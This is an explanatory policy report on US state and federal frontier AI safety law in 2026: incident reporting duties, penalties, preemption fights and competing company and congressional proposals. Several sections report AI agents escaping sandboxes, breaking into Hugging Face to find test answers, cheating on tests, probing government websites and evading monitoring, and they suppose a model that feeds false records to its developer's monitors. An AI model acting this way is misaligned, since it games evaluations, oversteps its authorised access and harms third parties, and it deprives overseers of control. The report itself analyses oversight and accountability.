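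The break-in is a cyberattack, but on the most natural reading it counts as a catastrophe only if it seriously harms more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A collapse in the software firm's share price wouldn't count toward the billion, because all three acts exclude lost share value.

Suppose instead that the model fed false records to the developer's monitoring system to conceal the break-in. The developer must report this if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the developer is the first to judge whether it does, and it has an incentive to conclude that the risk has not risen materially.

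If it discovered the deception at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, when all three laws will apply in full, it would have these deadlines:

| State | Report to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | March 21 |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on March 9 |
| Illinois | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | 9 a.m. on March 9 |

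In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a long internal investigation would not necessarily delay the deadline. The final Illinois act allows 72 hours, although CSIS gives the deadline as 15 days. Each state requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. If the model had hacked into a hospital and put patients in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

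New York might not receive a report, because its act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer that found a problem with an unreleased model while testing it in San Francisco could argue that New York's law did not apply.

None of the acts requires the developer to tell the software firm whose files the model read, though other laws or contracts might. The reports are also exempt from public records laws, so the firm could find out after the state does. There are sensible reasons for the exemption. A detailed account could show other attackers how to get in, and companies may report more candidly if their reports stay confidential.

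European rules cover more kinds of incident. CSIS reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident in its own right, to be reported within five days. The original break-in, which involved no deception or injuries, might therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California.

### How large is the fine?

If the developer had to report the incident and did not, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois could each seek the same for a first violation, for a maximum total of $3 million. If the developer had already broken the law in both New York and Illinois, each of those states could seek up to $3 million, raising the maximum total to $7 million.

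A large developer has, by definition, more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, or under 18 hours of sales, for any company that could have to pay it. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in $1 million in less than 11 minutes and the full $7 million in about 75 minutes.

Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity, the cost of a lawsuit and having to disclose internal documents in court than about the fine. The attorney general might find several violations in one episode, such as a breach of the company's framework, a misleading statement and a missing report, but the penalty would still hardly affect a decision whether to release a model worth billions. On the five tests, these laws bind the company and carry a penalty, but they largely let the company decide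 what to promise, and they give the attorney general no specific power to stop a release or order a company to fix a model. Only Illinois requires an outside check.

### Enforcement so far

Of the three frameworks, developers have had to follow only California's in 2026. The Midas Project tested it within weeks with a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, but the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The public has no official count of incidents yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals from January 1, 2027. New York's office must do so a year later, and the Illinois agency by the start of 2029.

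In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, so a private plaintiff who cites SB 53 against a developer must find another legal basis for the claim.

Attorneys general have also used older laws against AI companies. On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. The suits concern children's safety and accuse OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices for marketing ChatGPT as safe. Zweifel-Keegan sees a new willingness among attorneys general to act quickly against AI developers. Consumer protection laws don't depend on a 50-casualty threshold, and they generally allow a court to order a company to change its conduct. They may turn out to be the stronger state power for many harms, even though they weren't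 written with AI in mind.

### What the president can do without Congress

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an executive order alone cannot cancel a state statute. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it.

President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, puts pressure on the states. According to CSIS, the order creates a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws and outlines possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". The administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, had suggested a similar use of federal funding and called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work.

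The order did not stop the next two frontier laws. According to the National Law Review, Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later. Illinois followed in July. A threat to funding might still discourage a poorer state that depends more on federal grants, but it is hard to count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

The Justice Department has a harder task in court because Congress has not passed a frontier safety statute that SB 53 could contradict. It must show that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal law. It could argue that a state law places too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. California has a good answer, because several frontier developers have their headquarters there, and New York's act expressly covers only models with some connection to the state. A free speech argument might be more promising, since these laws mainly require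 companies to publish information. States can reply that governments have long required businesses to disclose facts about dangerous products.

The administration has concentrated on other kinds of AI law in at least two disputes:

- In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of people. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban.
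- In July the administration published a proposal aimed at state AI laws that it objected to on ideological grounds. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that it singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had already repealed.

A victory over Minnesota would not necessarily endanger SB 53, because a rule about what a product may generate raises different legal questions from a duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. A ruling that states cannot regulate AI models sold nationwide would be a much greater threat, because it could apply to nearly all state rules on AI models.

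In November the Justice Department formed another AI task force. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Its stated purpose is to police misuse, whereas the December 2025 order called for a task force to sue states. The department may therefore prosecute people for harmful uses of AI while opposing state laws meant to prevent some of those uses.

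### Where the state laws already give way

Washington can get around part of SB 53 without winning a lawsuit, because the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to disclose something that California required in a report, the contract would prevail. The clause spares companies from having to break either the law or a contract, but it also means that federal officials could create an exemption through a contract that the public may never see.

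California and New York may also accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own incident reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard includes comparable outside audits. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates state law, so a state could give legal force to federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary.

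California and Illinois also override their own cities. California's SB 53 displaces newer local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Legislators in both states evidently accept that having too many regulators can be a problem, at least when those regulators are local governments.

### One national rule or several state rules

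OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards instead of a patchwork of 50 states' laws, as Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, so that companies would have a single, predictable standard while Congress works on a lasting one.

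The best case for letting Washington override state AI laws is that the risks are national. A model released in one state is soon in use in all of them, and the worst dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, concern the whole country. The federal government has the classified intelligence and the weapons experts. During an emergency, separate filings with several state offices take up time that a company's safety staff should spend containing the model. State rules also face a democratic objection. If developers follow the strictest state's law everywhere, legislators in Sacramento or Albany are setting policy for people in Texas who cannot vote them out.

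That may already be happening. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects California, New York and Illinois to shape national policy, partly because many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard for all their customers. Companies did much the same with Europe's data protection law.

But this also weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template. A developer can write and publish a single framework. The differences in deadlines and audits are a nuisance, but a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to track them. The patchwork argument is much stronger for the hundreds of other state AI bills, many of which cover small businesses that only use AI.

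State officials mainly object to losing their laws before Congress has passed anything to replace them. In late 2025 dozens of attorneys general warned that rushing to block state laws "risks disastrous consequences for our communities". New York's Letitia James led the group with the attorneys general of North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire, so the objection was not limited to Democratic states. In a June 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), state lawmakers opposed the three-year preemption in the draft Great American AI Act because it would restrict legislators while the technology was changing rapidly.

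The draft's safety rules closely track the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so the dispute is largely about what else the states would lose. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because its preemption is so sweeping.

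On September 3, 2026, the sponsors of the three frontier laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It asks frontier developers to negotiate an agreement on the pace of AI development, with independent verification. It adds that this would not replace strong action by states, Congress or other countries, but doesn't mention preemption. The sponsors believe such coordinated efforts are "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe, because the technology is probably moving faster than governments can.

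That admission comes from the sponsors of the strongest AI safety laws in the country. It gives some support to the view that state legislation is the wrong tool for the largest risks, but none to the idea that removing it would make anyone safer. The sponsors were reacting to reports that AI agents had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Their laws define a critical safety incident in a way that means a developer might not have to report some of those events.

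## What did companies and governments do after the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, carrying out long computer tasks without step-by-step direction, and were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the test answers. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating in other ways, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

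The agents took some private data and login credentials, and copied private test material stored at Hugging Face into a public dataset. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI reported in August that the breach had not affected its own customers' data, though *Fortune* reported a month later that OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The model mainly responsible for the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so safeguards meant for customers would not have covered it.

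### How the breach came to light

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, the day the agents gained control of one of its research clusters. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI connected the two events and learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It announced its part in the events on July 21.

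OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found that agents had reached the internet. On July 5, OpenAI's security staff responded to an outage the agents had caused, made repairs and restarted the tests, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board. By July 8 the agents were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some should have prompted an earlier response.

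*The New York Times* reported in September that executives had brushed aside internal warnings, which is a more serious charge. According to OpenAI's August account, the leaders who needed the information never had it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must be told about a problem and who can stop or restart a run. These rules would help if information wasn't reaching leaders, but much less if executives heard the warnings and dismissed them.

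OpenAI asked the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate the models' behaviour independently, but limited them to the events of July 7 to 13, as Fortune (2026) reports. That week includes the attack on Hugging Face but not late May or July 5, when OpenAI had its best chances to prevent the attack. Their 91-page report therefore could not establish which executives knew what.

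OpenAI has also found more unauthorised activity by its agents as it has kept looking. In late July, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services that the agents had used during the incident, and a few more in other tests. By October 23 it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

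### Government websites and other companies' models

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two cases. At the Department of Education, agents found software keys for accessing government data but gathered only public information. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), they took freely available information and posted it elsewhere online. The SEC said nobody had accessed nonpublic information, and the Education Department found no sign of an effect on its website or databases. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

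Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen escapes similar to OpenAI's, and that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office, states that Meta's model hacked an outside system after a testing contractor set up the model's environment wrongly.

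### Two sets of responses

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Public officials |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Decides that its unreleased Astra model may have a critical level of hacking ability | |
| August 18 | Discloses a two-week pause in some training | |
| August | | Fifteen state attorneys general ask OpenAI for more details |
| August 24 | | Alabama issues a subpoena |
| August 26 | Publishes its technical report on the breach | |
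| September 20 | Stops a training run after a model reaches the internet | |
| September 25 | Announces a wider pause | |
| September 28 | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra becomes public | Florida asks a court to restrict OpenAI |
| October 1 | Resumes training | |

### What the pauses cost

The first pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the pause without exact dates, apparently after it had ended. The largest planned training run remained on hold afterwards. OpenAI reported great cost and delays but gave no monetary figure. It estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

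OpenAI had also promised to halt development at the Critical level. It treated Astra as possibly Critical before it had firm proof, let some work continue under its strictest controls, and kept much of the rest paused. That looks broadly consistent with the promise, although OpenAI itself judged whether the controls were good enough.

Anthropic, by contrast, said on August 14 that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI slowed down even though a delay could have hurt it with investors as well as customers. This weakens the argument that a company cannot pause while its rivals continue, at least for a pause of a few weeks.

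The second pause followed another escape on September 20, when a model training on a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and a public chatbot. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The 35-second halt system it described in November addresses the failed shutdown.

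OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than either pause. The company had planned to release the model in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took precautions over biological weapons but still put their products on sale. This time OpenAI gave up a planned release, which even the accord Altman signed the next day would not have required. The delay was fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

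### Who decided when it was safe to restart

OpenAI has been better at stopping than at judging when to start again. It restarted its tests after the July outage, and within days the agents broke into Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the further upgrades OpenAI made after that breach were also insufficient.

Before resuming on October 1, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The test was demanding enough to expose a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, but no outsider had to agree that OpenAI had done enough. On October 22 METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let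 agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, Reuters reports.

### What public officials did

President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development. He had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents. The commission can demand records from the weeks that METR and Redwood did not review, but both companies can keep training models while it investigates.

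State officials were more aggressive. CyberScoop reports that 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more information and that Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall then issued a subpoena. Unlike METR, an attorney general can ask a court to enforce a demand for documents.

Florida went further when Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argued that the company could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The request was part of a lawsuit that Florida had filed on June 1, before the Hugging Face breach (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

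The escapes gave Florida new evidence for an existing case. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the filing cites AI systems that had "infiltrated government websites". That claim goes further than the two federal agencies' statements support, but the attack on Hugging Face was serious in itself.

OpenAI had already paused its training when Uthmeier filed, and it resumed three days later. The injunction he wanted would have stopped the company from deciding for itself when to end the pause.

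### Could a public body have ordered the pauses?

No federal agency had clear power to order either one. The June testing scheme and CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and export controls are poorly suited to an experiment inside an American company. The Federal Trade Commission could ask a court for an order, but it would need evidence of unfair or deceptive conduct.

California's attorney general could not have used SB 53 to halt the training either. The law might not even have required OpenAI to report the breach. The known damage was modest, so the duty to report would probably depend on whether the agents' deception had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have some trouble arguing that the deception had not done so, because the company has called the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control.

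OpenAI itself has called for changes to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. Before July, it already monitored many of its training runs, but not the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying what the agents did. Still, a legal duty to monitor such tests would have covered a gap in OpenAI's voluntary rules.

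The main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access to computers and lets some victims sue for damages or a court order. But its main offences require intent, and a court would have to decide whose intent counts when no person directed the break-in. Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, chose to work with OpenAI on the investigation. Other people could sue only if they had suffered damage or loss themselves, and citing SB 53 would not let them collect its penalties.

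The remaining option is an injunction like the one Florida requested, in which a state judge orders a company to change its conduct. Florida would have to connect training done elsewhere to harm to people in Florida, and the judge would have to assess the company's safeguards without the specialist staff that the FDA has. A badly drafted order could also do damage. OpenAI moved safety research into its new secure environments before other work, and a blanket ban on training might have stopped that research too.

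There is a good case for leaving the emergency stop with the company, which sees the alarm first and can act within minutes. Restarting is less urgent, so an outsider has time to check the repairs. In drug trials, for example, a company under an FDA clinical hold needs the agency's permission to resume. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI resumed training three days later, and no public body had to approve its evidence.

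## Why has Congress not turned the promises into law?

Congress could give a public body the power to approve such a restart, or to keep a dangerous model from reaching customers. Several frontier developers have asked Congress for a federal law, though they disagree about how much power the government should get. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Dario Amodei first called for a slowdown in September.

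### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. OpenAI asks Congress to base a national law on the California, New York and Illinois acts, with a yearly outside audit like the one Illinois requires. It also asks Congress to give CAISI permanent legal status, more money and access to classified computers.

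Once CAISI had the staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block the release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. That would protect companies from agency delays, but it would also let Congress undo the testing rule by underfunding CAISI.

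OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", so it might not have applied to the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face breach.

On liability, OpenAI wants companies to remain accountable for severe harms and does not want "blanket safe harbors". A safe harbor shields a company from lawsuits if it has followed certain rules. OpenAI's wording would still allow narrower protections.

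Amodei wants the government to have much more power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what Amodei would put into law:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
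2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release that poses an unacceptable risk, and can also block training or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
4. A company waits before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen give the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days.
5. The law moderates how quickly AI abilities advance across the whole industry.

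The second principle would give officials the power they lacked during OpenAI's pauses to halt the training themselves or refuse to let it resume. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, so that officials can't block models through secret or arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has reason to care about that after how the Commerce Department and the Pentagon treated it.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a company should pay for harm it causes by failing to exercise reasonable care, even if it followed the AI law. Amodei would also let states go further than the federal law "in most areas".

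Anthropic has adopted a milder version of the fourth principle. According to Stanton, it waits 14 days after training a model before using that model to improve future ones. It also delayed training its next model from November to January.

Anthropic had earlier circulated a narrower proposal in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential draft that *Politico* obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could be paid by the companies they tested, as long as the payment didn't depend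 on the result.

"Imminent" is a demanding test, because officials might have strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a weapon but none that anybody was about to try. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had promoted since June. In December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that he had not read the text, and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Lawmakers now have two rather different accounts of what Anthropic wants, one in the draft and one in the essay.

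### The other companies' proposals

On November 30, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles, as quoted by Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes, an education technologist, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." Neither principle specifies who would test the safeguards, who could stop a company that went ahead anyway, or who would pay if the safeguards failed.

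That is too harsh, because a limit can change over time and still bind at any given moment. But someone has to measure it, and Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

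*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. Google proposes an industry-funded, government-supervised Federal AI Regulation Organization. Developers would submit their own certification to this organization before releasing a "significantly more capable" model. Established audit firms would then review each developer every year, at first mainly to check whether it had followed its own process. The proposal resembles the FINRA-style body that Demis Hassabis proposed over the summer, but self-certification is a much weaker check than stockbrokers face.

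Meta rejects government review before release. Mark Zuckerberg would instead give officials partly trained models, along with technical staff. Officials would see a model earlier than under most of the other proposals but could not block its release. Microsoft took the strictest position in a 2023 paper, calling for a regulator to license both powerful models and the data centres that train them. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios at the end of November 2026 that "there is no path forward without regulation", which is far less specific than the call for licensing.

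| Proposal | Who would test | Who could block a release | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (June 2026) | CAISI and certified outside assessors | Only the developer | Developers, with no blanket protection |
| Amodei (November 2026) | Government agencies or organisations they license | The government | Developers that fail to take reasonable care |
| Google | The developer, with annual outside audits | No official with discretion to refuse | No proposal listed |
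| Meta | The government, during training | Only the developer | No proposal listed |
| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testers, as part of licensing | The licensing body | No proposal listed |

The last three entries on liability reflect the chart by Pielemeier and colleagues, which doesn't compare the companies on that subject. Existing liability law would continue to apply unless Congress changed it.

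### The bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the bill that came closest to a Senate vote. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, compared with at most 30 days under Trump's voluntary scheme. Developers would have 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. The 30-day reporting deadline is longer than the ordinary deadline in any of the three state laws.

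Republican leaders were negotiating a different bill. In *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Rozen (2026) reports that the majority leader, John Thune, and the Commerce Committee chairman, Ted Cruz, were in talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their plan would place a duty of care on developers, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking those steps and send government auditors to test its products. Federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a model. The plan would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

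OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Semafor that without bipartisan agreement the committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

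The draft Great American AI Act pairs safety rules like those of the three states with the broad three-year preemption that Bullock and state lawmakers opposed. OpenAI asks for narrower preemption that would cover only frontier safety and leave child protection and electricity to the states. Amodei mostly opposes preemption. So not all the companies that want a federal law need the broad preemption clause, which has caused the most trouble.

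John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a bill on kill switches, ways to shut an AI system down quickly. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, which strengthened the case for requiring a kill switch. But a switch can't help much once outsiders are running a downloaded model on their own computers. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) listed kill switches among the subjects of bills still waiting in Congress.

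Some Republicans want strict rules. Josh Hawley of Missouri has cited national security in calling for mandatory testing before release, and he and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### How one senator stopped Warner's bill

The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on a contested bill, and the process can take days. It can skip that process by unanimous consent. A senator asks for the bill to pass, the presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the bill passes within moments. A single objection ends the request, no matter how many senators support the bill.

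Warner made such a request on September 29, hours before the White House released the accord. He called the bill, which did not yet have a number, "as pared down as possible" and said every senator he had spoken to agreed on the need to act. Cruz's objection was enough to block the request.

The Senate therefore never voted on the bill. Warner could try the ordinary route, but Cruz controlled the committee and Thune controlled the Senate's schedule, and both were working on the rival plan. A bill this important was unlikely to pass without a single objection, but the request did make Cruz explain his position in public. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges".

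The two senators disagree about how to stop a release. A judge has no stake in whether an agency looks tough or a company makes money, but has no staff who can examine a frontier model, and hearings take time. Letting the board impose a short delay, which a company could challenge in court, might satisfy both senators' concerns.

House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" after meeting Trump and the executives, but did not commit to any legislation. Trump had said two weeks earlier that existing law gave the government adequate tools. When asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

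### What has changed since the elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in November and will take over in January. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In early December, the outgoing Congress was still considering limits on AI chip exports, which members might add to the annual defence bill (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, The Washington Sun, December 2026). These limits would restrict Chinese developers and American chip sellers, but would not require American developers to keep their safety promises.

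A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said AI will be "a top priority of the new Democratic majority". In October, Maria Cantwell, the most senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework that gives the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

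Bernie Sanders wants Congress to go much further by pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91 percent of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

The new majority will still need Republican votes, because ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration's ideology "will veto anything enacted" and that a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of inaction. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects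 the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard could follow.

### Why some people oppose these bills

Cruz warned against legislating "hastily". AI changes so quickly that a threshold set in law may soon cover the wrong models. The usual remedy is to legislate a general duty and let an agency update the details, which is roughly what Warner's board would do. But that gives the agency more discretion, and Cruz objected to the bill partly because it gave officials too much of it. Opponents who make both complaints leave very little room for any federal safety law.

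Rivalry with China is a more serious worry. Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month", and Warner's bill would give officials at least 45 days. If China reached a decisive ability first, American safety rules would not protect Americans from it. Amodei answers that the United States can slow down safely if it also blocks exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, keeps Chinese companies out of data centres abroad, and protects its models from theft and copying.

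A review may delay a release by less time than the review takes, because a company can submit a model while it finishes other work. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and shelved a model without China taking the lead. This is only modest evidence, because Anthropic and Google kept going. An industry-wide slowdown would be a harder test, and Amodei's argument depends on export controls that Congress was still debating.

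The third objection concerns small developers and open models. David Sacks argues that rules designed for a big lab with one family of models don't work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building. Nobody can recall an open model's weights after release, so a government that wanted to prevent harm from them would have to act beforehand, and a strict review could discourage companies from publishing weights at all. Safety advocates reply, as VandeHei and Allen note, that small, downloadable models can be dangerous too, since users can remove their guardrails.

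Most of the proposals would spare ordinary small companies. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI's evaluation only for the most capable systems, and Amodei's five principles concern frontier models. A small firm that customises a very large open model might still have to follow the rules, depending on how the law defined a developer.

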